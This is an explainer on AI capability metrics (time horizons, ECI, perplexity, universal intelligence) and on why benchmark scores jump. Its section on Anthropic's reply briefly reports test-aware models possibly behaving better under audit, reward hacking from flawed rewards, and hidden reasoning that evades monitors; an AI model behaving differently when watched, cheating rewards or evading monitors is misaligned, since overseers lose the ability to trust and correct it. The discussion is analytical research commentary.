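The figures are also very uncertain for tasks this long. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, and the lower end is only 25 minutes above the central estimate for Opus 4.5. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. It now warns that any horizon above 16 hours is unreliable with its current tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and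 colleagues, November 2026) adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. This uncertainty makes the example poor evidence of how much better Opus 4.6 was, though it is still a good argument against treating minutes as a measure of ability.

### What Epoch and METR say their numbers mean

Epoch AI makes the bolder claim of the two, that the ECI is linear. It says a 10-point jump should in theory be equally "impressive" from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150. It calls a single score meaningless by itself, but treats a change in the trend's slope as a sign that progress has sped up or slowed down. It also grants that other things people care about, such as time horizons, may not be linear in ECI points.

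Under the formula, a ten-point gain always multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same amount. But no one has an independent measure of impressiveness, so we can't check whether all ten-point gains are equally impressive. In simulations, Epoch AI could reliably detect a doubling of the rate of progress within two to three months. Such simulations can show that the method would detect a change in how fast the index rises, but not that such a change reflects a change in how fast ability grows.

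METR is more cautious about its numbers. In its list of limitations, one of the original method's main authors says they have "no idea" whether the true horizon of Opus 4.5 was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Doubling the horizon does not double the share of work that AI can take over, since a model that fails half as often may fail in more complicated ways that take more human effort to deal with. Horizons also vary between kinds of work, and were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight than for software tasks. The author stands by the long-run rate of doubling but puts little weight on any one model's horizon.

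That position has good support. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that doubles every horizon doesn't affect the doubling time, because it raises the whole trend line without changing its slope.

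The choice of tasks can change the slope of the trend, however. When METR enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks, its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Shifts like these, up for recent models and down for older ones, shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. A change of tasks could therefore make progress appear to speed up by a quarter, but it could not come close to producing a hundredfold increase in time horizons since GPT-4.

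### What an order can still show

Some gaps can be ranked by size however the scale is stretched. The gap between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6 includes the gap between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, so it is larger on every scale that keeps the models in order. When gaps don't overlap, the order of the models doesn't show which is larger, but people can often judge roughly. Most would agree that a professor of mathematics is further ahead of a six-year-old than of a colleague, even without a unit to measure the distance.

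Forecasts made on a scale with doubtful spacing can also be tested. In January 2026 Cotra forecast that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By early March, Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, and Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative. We can check such a forecast without knowing whether a 24-hour horizon means twice the intelligence of a 12-hour one, because the forecast is about which tasks a model will complete, and rescaling the axis doesn't change that.

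The history of measuring temperature offers some hope of doing better. Early thermometers also gave different readings, and physicists had no true scale to check them against. They improved theory and instruments together until thermodynamics gave them a scale that didn't depend on mercury or any other liquid. AI researchers have some advantages over psychologists in trying to develop such a scale, since they can run a model thousands of times, reset it, and remove one part to see what changes. But they have no theory of capability comparable to thermodynamics. Their measures also differ far more than mercury and alcohol thermometers did, with one showing progress as a straight line and another as an exponential curve.

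### Measuring in money

Money might be a better scale because it has a true zero and equal units, and it measures something people care about. An ECI of 300 is hard to interpret without knowing what a model at that level can do, whereas most people understand what it means for unemployment or a company's output to double. Time horizons may seem to convert easily into money, because employers pay for labour by the hour, so a model that handles tasks twice as long could be worth about twice as much.

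The evidence for this link is weak. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's chance of completing it. METR's author would have expected the price to reflect the hours a job takes, and does not know why the correlation is missing. As horizons grew from about one hour to about five in 2025 and 2026, METR's studies of software engineers found productivity effects ranging from a 20% loss to a 20% gain.

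*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on work inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the horizons estimated from models' ECI scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap is expected, because METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can mark them, while office work is messier, and METR found that models do worse on messy tasks. Even so, a ratio of 33 is too large for anyone to judge the value of a model's work from its benchmark results.

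Measuring money directly avoids this conversion, but money also depends on many things other than ability. A firm may pay a high price for the best model in March and a low price for the same model in June, after a competitor has matched it. Value can also change abruptly when ability does not. A METR author points out that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. For such a task, improving from 90% to 97% adds almost no monetary value, while improving from 97% to 99% may win the whole market.

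## What a score above the human range could mean

Many forecasts about AI concern machines more capable than any person. An IQ score, as a rank among people, can't describe such a machine.

On the bell curve, about 1 person in 76 billion has an IQ of 200 or more. Only a little over 8 billion people are alive, so if someone tested them all, the best result would correspond to an IQ of about 195. Even for a score of 160, a publisher would have to test nearly a million people to base it on 30 real test-takers instead of an extrapolation. A test also can't measure ability beyond its hardest items, and two models solved all 35 puzzles on the Mensa Norway test. People with a reported IQ above 200 usually got it from the old formula, which divided mental age by actual age and produced such scores far more often.

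### An IQ of 6,455

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines learning that a future AI will have an IQ of 6,455. He argues that we would have no idea what it could do, or even whether it had the general intelligence of an ordinary adult, because it might be a set of special-purpose programs that are superb at IQ questions and little else. Sanghi's 2003 program for solving series was a modest example of such a specialized system.

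An IQ score of 6,455 would be hard to interpret. As a rank, it is about 424 standard deviations above the mean, which is so rare that the number of people needed to expect one such score has almost 39,000 digits. As an old-style quotient, it would describe a ten-year-old who performs like a typical 645-year-old. On the 35-puzzle Mensa Norway test, where each right answer is worth three points, the AI would have to solve about 2,136 puzzles.

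One could still try to predict what the AI would achieve by extending the patterns psychologists have found in people. Schmidt and Hunter's correlation of 0.51 between intelligence and job performance would put the AI 216 standard deviations above the average worker. Clearer Thinking found almost no correlation above an IQ of 92, which would make the AI about as good at its job as anyone else above that level. For a person with an IQ of 115, the two predictions are only about half a standard deviation apart. Neither study has evidence about which pattern would hold beyond the human range.

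Bostrom asks which important tasks an AI could do, such as hacking, planning, persuading people and inventing technology. Researchers who still want a single number need one that doesn't depend on human norms.

### Universal intelligence

In 2007 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything in which the agent can act and earn rewards, such as a maze or a card game. Their formula is

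Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

where Υ(π) is the intelligence of agent π and the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

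The formula is a weighted average of results, so it faces Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection that somebody has to choose the weights. Legg and Hutter try to avoid that choice by taking the weights from mathematics.

Suppose there are only two environments. In A, the same one of two buttons always gives a reward, and the shortest program for this environment is 3 bits long. In B, the button that gives the reward changes according to a pattern, and the shortest program is 5 bits long. (Real programs are much longer.) A then has a weight of 1/8 and B a weight of 1/32.

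| Agent | Reward in A | Reward in B | Υ if A has 3 bits and B has 5 | Υ if A has 5 bits and B has 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| Flexible | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.106 | 0.144 |

With the original lengths, the simpler environment counts four times as much, so the rigid agent is more intelligent even though it fails almost completely in B.

The last column shows why the choice of reference machine matters. The reference machine is, in effect, the programming language in which the lengths of programs are measured. A language with a built-in command for changing patterns might need only 3 bits for B and 5 for A, and the flexible agent would then easily get the higher score. The lengths in two languages can differ by no more than the length of a program that translates between them, but even a 100-bit translator allows a weight to change by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about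 10³⁰. In 2015 Hutter and Jan Leike proved that for any agent a computer can run, some reference machine puts it almost at the top of the scale. So somebody still has to choose the weights by choosing the language. Requiring a simple and natural language doesn't settle the choice, because there is no agreed definition of "natural".

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, either. Finding the shortest program for an environment means ruling out every shorter one, but some of those run forever, and no general method can identify which. Researchers have therefore tested agents on samples of environments. Pereyda and Holder (2025), in *The Artificial Intelligence Quotient (AIQ)*, describe one attempt that used a hundred thousand environments and another that rarely produced a complex program because it drew them at random. They also complain that computer-generated environments test nothing recognisable,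 so a poor result doesn't show what the agent is bad at.

### A quotient based on complexity

Pereyda and Holder would rather start from existing tests. (Their quotient is unrelated to the 2026 AIQ Benchmark by Galatzer-Levy and colleagues.) They define the complexity of a test as

C(μ) = ∫₀¹ MDL(V, μ) dV

where MDL(V, μ), the minimum description length, is the size of the smallest agent that reaches performance V on test μ. The integral averages this size over all levels of performance from 0 to 1. If a 10-kilobyte agent can reach any score up to 50%, and anything better takes 50 kilobytes, the complexity is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = 30.

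Each test then gets a position in an imaginary space. More complex tests lie further from the centre, and tests that demand similar things lie in similar directions. A set of tests marks out a shape, an agent's results shrink it, and the remaining volume is the agent's AIQ. A second arithmetic test would add little volume to a set that already had one, so a developer would gain little by focusing on the subject with the most tests. More complex tests also count for more, whereas in Legg and Hutter's formula each added bit of complexity makes an environment count for less.

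But a volume behaves differently from an average. Suppose two unrelated tests have complexities of 30 and 20, and the shape is a right-angled triangle with an area of ½ × 30 × 20 = 300. An agent that scores 50% on both tests gets ½ × 15 × 10 = 75, a quarter of the maximum. An agent with 100% on one test and 0% on the other scores 0. In a space with ten dimensions, about the number of broad abilities that some psychologists distinguish in people, a 10% improvement on every test would multiply the AIQ by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6.

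The smallest agent is also impossible to calculate in practice, so Pereyda and Holder approximate it. They warn that a bad choice of baseline agent could make the results highly inaccurate. So far they have tried the method on simple tasks and left large modern systems to future work.

### Predicting text

AI companies have long used another measure that needs no human norms. They begin by training a language model to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, a stage they call pretraining. The model gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss depends on the probabilities p₁ to p_N that it gave to the N tokens that actually came next:

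loss = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

perplexity = exp(loss)

Suppose a model gave the next four tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/4. Its loss is (0.69 + 2.08 + 1.39 + 1.39)/4 = 1.39, and its perplexity is 4. This means its average uncertainty was the same as in a choice between four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each of the four tokens a probability of 1/2 would have a lower loss, 0.69, and a lower perplexity, 2.

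A good predictor is also a good compressor, because a token to which the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to store. The first model could store the four tokens in 1 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 8 bits and the second in 4. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that a model's intelligence comes mainly from learning to compress text, and that most other techniques only make use of that intelligence. He wants companies to compare their models by perplexity. Perplexity is a single number for broad ability, it doesn't max out as quickly as ordinary benchmarks, and developers can measure it before the later stages of training.

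Pachocki published the loss of each of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed set of the company's own code, which it had kept out of their training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra had a loss of 0.761 and an unreleased model 0.732. If these figures use natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to 2.1 for the unreleased model.

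Most of the fall is recent. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) estimates that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that GPT-5.2 was barely better on this measure than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. Few users would say that OpenAI's models improved so little in that time. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the sudden bend in the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but adds that OpenAI admits the test set was small.

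Like Bostrom's IQ of 6,455, a loss figure doesn't tell us what a model will be able to do. Pachocki reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects more transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but says he doesn't know what they will be. At the recent rate, loss would fall from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months.

Nobody knows how low the loss can go. Some text is impossible to predict, so even a perfect model would have a loss above zero. If the lowest possible loss were 0.65, the step from 0.761 to 0.732 would cover about a quarter of the remaining distance, but it would cover only about a twentieth if the lowest possible loss were 0.20. The forum post *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares loss to reaction time in people, which is related to intelligence but doesn't rise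 or fall in proportion to it.

### OpenAI's proposed limit

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue that people need such limits to stay in control. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before it passed each one. They suggest measuring capability by perplexity, which OpenAI calls its "closest approximation of model IQ".

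Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it or what would happen if one didn't. They did say the limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a comment on the proposal, dismisses it as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That seems too harsh for a first proposal, but it does not yet restrict anyone because it has no number and nobody to enforce it.

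Perplexity is also an odd choice for measuring how far AI exceeds people. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were worse at predicting the next token than even a small version of GPT-3, which was not superintelligent. A limit on perplexity can therefore cap models at the level of an earlier model, but it can't specify how far above human ability they may be.

Loss per token is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, explains that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 90. If one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 150, their losses per token are 0.9 and 0.6. Dividing each model's total loss on the same text by the number of characters would remove this particular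 problem.

### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but gave three reasons not to base a limit on it alone. The fullest account of his figures is in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

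Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 0.225 for an unreleased model in November 2026. Each company uses its own data and units, so these values can't be compared directly with OpenAI's, which look far higher. Kaplan warned that only the shapes of the two curves are comparable (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

Kaplan's first objection is that loss misses what models gain after pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the next stage, developers reward a model for good answers and successful work. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

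| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of about 0.279, but their AECI scores rose from 130 to 140.5. In Kaplan's view, a low loss guarantees a minimum level of capability but doesn't limit how capable a model can be.

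Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress such a limit would not stop. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, ECI scores at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as those of the best such models (95% confidence interval 35 to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, particularly once a cap gave companies a reason to focus entirely on the later stages of training.

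The second objection is that companies could easily make their models' loss higher than it needs to be. For example, they could change the last steps of pretraining or add other training goals, with little effect on the finished product. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so companies would lose almost no revenue by doing this. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives a similar example of a model that never uses the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but if one token in a thousand contained a Z and the model gave each of those a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰, its loss would rise by 0.1, more than the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Faking a low ECI score is harder, because a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results.

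Kaplan's last objection concerns safety. Companies that could not improve pretraining might take smaller models and train them with heavier reinforcement learning, where one badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. He supports this with an automated audit of four Claude models, in which a lower score means less misaligned behaviour. The scores fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, through 3.10 and 2.79 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. As Kaplan partly acknowledges, this is weak evidence because it covers only four models. Fable 5.2 was also the best at noticing that it might be in a test, so it may have behaved better because of the audit. OpenAI has the opposite concern, because models with a lower loss can do more without writing down their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan expects the models that do the monitoring to improve as well.

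Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add an index of finished models' capabilities, such as the ECI. A cap requires only that models be ranked correctly, so the doubtful spacing of ECI points matters less here than for claims about the speed of progress. But someone would still have to decide where to put the cap, and we can't tell what a model can do from an ECI of 190 any more than from a loss of 0.70. Kaplan therefore also wants to measure how much AI speeds up AI research and to test directly whether models can evade the systems that monitor them. These measures are closer to Bostrom's list of tasks than to an IQ, because each concerns a particular thing an AI can do.

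## How a small gain in ability becomes a large jump in score

A model's benchmark scores can jump even when its ability improves steadily. Sometimes the jump comes only from how the test converts ability into a score. In other cases, a modest gain takes the model past a threshold that matters to its users, such as being able to finish a whole job.

### Steep benchmarks

A rise from 140 to 150 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) adds 20 percentage points to a model's expected score on WeirdML but 47 on ARC-AGI, which has the steeper slope.

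Suppose a company releases five models, each 10 ECI points ahead of the last. The formula that Epoch AI uses predicts these scores:

| ECI | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 12% | 0.5% |
| 130 | 23% | 4% |
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 160 | 76% | 95% |

Someone who followed only ARC-AGI would see very little from the first two models and a breakthrough with the fourth, while WeirdML alone would show fairly steady progress.

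The slope, α, also determines how many ECI points the steep part spans. Each point multiplies a model's odds of success by exp(α). Going from 20% to 80% raises the odds from 1/4 to 4, a factor of 16, so it takes ln 16 / α points. That is about 35 points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI.

After a jump on a steep benchmark, scores can barely move, because the model has already solved nearly everything. Going from 160 to 170 would add only about 4 percentage points on ARC-AGI. A small rise near the top or bottom of a benchmark is therefore as poor a guide to the size of an improvement as a large rise in the middle. (This comparison takes the even spacing of ECI points for granted, which is itself doubtful.)

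### Tasks with many steps

Someone who adds up a long column of figures has to get every addition right, because one mistake spoils the total. Suppose a task has n steps of this kind and a model gets each one right with probability p. Suppose also that the steps are independent, so that success on one doesn't change the chance of success on the next, and that the model never repairs a mistake. Then

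chance of completing the task = pⁿ

On a task with 20 steps, raising p from 0.90 to 0.99 lifts the chance of success from 12% to 82%. To find the length of task that a model completes half the time, set pⁿ = 0.5 and take logarithms of both sides, which gives n ln p = ln 0.5, and so

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

| Chance of getting one step right | Success on 20 steps | Success on 100 steps | Length at 50% success |
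|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 12% | 0.003% | 7 steps |
| 0.95 | 36% | 0.6% | 14 steps |
| 0.99 | 82% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 0.995 | 90% | 61% | 138 steps |
| 0.999 | 98% | 90% | 693 steps |

When p is close to 1, the length is roughly 0.69 / (1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles the length. Whether going from 0.99 to 0.995 is a small gain depends on the measure, since it adds only half a percentage point of accuracy but halves the number of mistakes.

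*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) argues that benchmarks of short tasks can therefore make progress look slower than it is. A model with 99% accuracy per step needs to gain half a percentage point to double the length of task it can complete. The next doubling takes a quarter of a point, and the one after that an eighth. A chart of single-step accuracy would flatten while time horizons kept growing exponentially.

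Sinha and colleagues designed a task to test how length alone affects a model's performance, so it requires no planning or outside knowledge. The model gets a dictionary in which each five-letter word stands for a whole number from −99 to 99. On each turn it is given one word and has to look up that word's number and add it to a running total. The researchers tested Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and had them answer without reasoning first.

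All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones, though a one-turn test would have shown almost no difference between most of them.

In another version, the model received many words at once, and the researchers measured the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even very large models could handle at most about six words. With it, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If every step had the same independent chance of success, GPT-5's result would correspond to 99.99% accuracy per step and Claude 4 Sonnet's to 99.95%. A difference of 0.04 percentage points per step would then produce a fivefold difference in length.

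### When steps affect each other

In practice, the difficulty of a step depends on where it comes in a task. Sinha and colleagues found that when models kept a running total, their accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. The growing amount of text may have caused this, or a model's own mistakes may have led it to make more. To separate these explanations, they rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers.

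At turn 100, models were less accurate than at the start even when the record of earlier answers contained no mistakes, and their accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters lost almost no accuracy when the record was long but correct, though mistakes in it still made them less accurate. For Qwen3 models that reason before answering, accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong.

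In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) checked the formula pⁿ directly. They chained school arithmetic problems so that the answer to one became a number in the next, and gave the chains to a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B Instruct.

| Problems in the chain | Predicted by pⁿ | Observed | Observed after training on chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | 83% | 86% |
| 2 | 69% | 35% | 59% |
| 3 | 57% | 20% | 36% |

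More training on single problems hardly helped. It raised accuracy to 83.2% on one problem and 39.4% on two, while accuracy on three fell slightly, to 18.4%. Motwani and colleagues conclude that long tasks demand extra skills, such as keeping track of intermediate results. They write the chance of still being right after step j as

sⱼ = p σⱼ sⱼ₋₁

where σⱼ is the model's reliability at the extra work that step j involves. For the second problem in a chain, the table implies that σ was about 0.51 before training on chains and 0.79 afterwards.

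Training on chains therefore added only 3 percentage points on single problems but more than 20 on pairs. Most of the improvement on pairs came from a skill that single problems do not test, and little of it came from compounding the small gain on single problems.

The same steps can become harder when they are part of a longer task. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) had the model Qwen3-8B work through a chain of small calculations, each using the previous result. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 (72%) when the same steps began a 48-step task. In follow-up experiments on two models, much of the drop seemed to come from the longer lists of numbers in the instructions.

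Error correction works in the opposite direction. Suppose a model notices and repairs a share c of its mistakes before they do any harm. Only the rest can ruin the task, so the length at 50% success becomes roughly

n ≈ 0.69 / ((1 − p)(1 − c))

With p at 0.99, a model that repairs none of its mistakes manages 69 steps. It manages about 138 if it repairs half of them and about 690 if it repairs nine in ten. Repairing nineteen in twenty would double that length. The model's first-attempt accuracy is the same in every case, so a benchmark that marks only first attempts at short questions would not detect the improvement.

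### A half-life for AI agents

METR measures the length of a task by the time a person needs, and few real tasks come with a list of equal steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, gets around this by supposing that an AI agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time. This is the formula pⁿ with minutes instead of steps, and it is also how radioactive atoms decay. The agent's 50% time horizon, T, is then its half-life:

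chance of success = 2^(−t/T)

where t is the length of the task. Doubling the length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The same improvement in the half-life can look like a breakthrough or a small gain, depending on the length of the tasks in the benchmark. If the half-life rises from 30 minutes to 2 hours, success on one-hour tasks goes from 25% to 71%. Success on eight-hour tasks goes from almost nothing to 6%, so the system still nearly always fails them.

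The half-life also gives the length of task that an agent can complete at a stricter success rate. This length is about a third of T at 80%, a seventh at 90% and a seventieth at 99%. An agent with a time horizon of one hour would reach 99% only on tasks that take a person less than a minute.

METR's data fit this model only roughly. According to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), AI models' horizons are four to six times shorter at 80% success than at 50%, whereas a constant failure rate would make them three times shorter. The results for people fit much worse. People completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours. At a constant failure rate, they would have completed less than 1% of the tasks that took 12 hours, but they completed more than 20%.

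Hamilton (2026) refitted the data with a more flexible curve that statisticians use for survival times, the Weibull curve. One way to write it is

chance of success = 2^(−(t/T)^k)

Ord's model is the case where k is 1. If k is less than 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best of them, and about 0.37 for people. This persuaded Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, to give up the constant rate in February 2026. The shape matters most for tasks much shorter or longer than the time horizon:

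| Length of task | k = 1 | k = 0.6 | k = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the time horizon | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| Equal to the time horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Four times the time horizon | 6% | 20% | 31% |

Hamilton suggests that people are better at correcting their errors, so that someone who gets through the start of a task seldom fails later. That may be true, but the curve can't establish it, because Zhao proves that a mixture of tasks with different constant failure rates can produce the same shape. For example, suppose an agent has a half-life of 20 minutes on hard tasks and 3 hours on easy ones, and half the tasks of every length are hard. It succeeds on 46% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks, whereas a single constant failure rate that matched the one-hour result would predict only 4% on four-hour tasks. Nearly all the four-hour tasks the agent completes are easy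 ones, and it doesn't become more reliable as it works.

The data also don't settle how reliable agents are on short tasks. The Weibull curve and METR's curve fit about equally well, but Ord notes that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's curve does. A time horizon measured at 50% reliability is therefore of little use to anyone who needs 99%.

### All-or-nothing marking

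A task with only one step can produce a jump too, if the test has a pass mark. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes the simplest case. A model of size s produces work of varying quality, Zₛ, and the benchmark reports only how often the quality exceeds a threshold τ:

Aₛ = P(Zₛ > τ)

Suppose the marks for each model's essays follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5, and the pass mark is 60. Five models whose essays average 50, 55, 60, 65 and 70 marks would pass 2%, 16%, 50%, 84% and 98% of the time. Each 5-mark rise in the average raises the pass rate by 14 percentage points at either end of this range and by 34 in the middle.

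The jump is sharper when the models' scores vary less. With a standard deviation of 2, the model that averages 55 would pass less than 1% of the time, and the model that averages 65 would pass more than 99% of the time. Someone who saw only the pass rates might think the two models had little in common.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Researchers have argued since 2022 about how many of the jumps in AI's record have causes like these. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller models lack it, so that it couldn't have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. The paper listed dozens of examples. On one set of arithmetic problems, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero, and scores rose sharply at 13 billion. On MMLU, the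 benchmark of exam questions, models with about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

In the most striking case, the largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance on a test called Word in Context. Its developers suggested that the model's design might be the cause, but Google's PaLM later beat chance with a similar design and 540 billion parameters. If abilities can appear this way, a dangerous one might also appear without warning in a larger model.

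Wei and colleagues themselves pointed out that strict marking might hide gradual progress. On six of the tasks, small models got better at predicting the right answer as they grew, even though their scores stayed near chance. But Wei and colleagues thought this explained only part of the pattern, since jumps also occurred on tasks where the model only chooses between options.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring method explains most of the jump. Their argument starts from the same formula as for long tasks. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the share of perfect answers rises from 3% to 17% to 59%, while the average number of wrong digits falls steadily from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5.

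"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested this explanation on GPT-3's arithmetic by keeping the models' answers and changing only the marking. When each answer was scored by how many digits needed correcting, the jump became a smooth improvement. The paper also gave the models more questions and found that even the small ones scored above chance. A short test can miss this, since a model with a 3% success rate would get every question on a 20-question test wrong more than half the time.

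The same paper examines BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks and the source of many reported jumps. Two of its 39 scoring methods accounted for over 92% of the jumps, and both give either full marks or none. This evidence is weakened by the fact that some methods are used more than others, since a method that scores most of the tasks will also turn up in most of the jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues also ran a more convincing, direct test. They rescored tasks on which Google's LaMDA models had shown jumps, using the probability that each model gave to the right option, and the jumps disappeared. They also created jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

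### Jumps that remain under smoother measures

Marking does not explain every jump, because some remain under a finer measure. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) reported examples in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models from scratch on the same collection of text and compared their test scores with their pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. On eight of twelve tests, scores improved smoothly from the start. On the other four, which were exam questions and arithmetic in English and Chinese, models did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2. The two sets of exam questions showed the same threshold when Du and colleagues measured the probability of the right answer instead of the number of right answers.

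This is good evidence for a real threshold but not for a leap, because scores climbed gradually once the loss fell below 2.2. Someone who had tested only models with a loss above 2.2 would have had no reason to expect the climb, so the result fits the unpredictability in Wei and colleagues' definition better than the popular idea of a sudden breakthrough.

Researchers usually train only one model of each size, so luck in a single training run can also look like an effect of size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025; not the Zhao who studied half-lives) trained hundreds of small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting values and the order of the training data. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, with some models failing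 almost completely and others doing well. Depending on the seed, a chart of score against size could show a smooth rise or a sudden jump.

A model's chance of landing in the successful cluster grew gradually with its size. Suppose every model scores either 5% or 85%, and the chance of scoring 85% is 20%, 50% and 80% at three increasing sizes. The average score rises steadily, from 21% to 45% to 69%. But a researcher who trains one model of each size will often see a jump from 5% to 85%.

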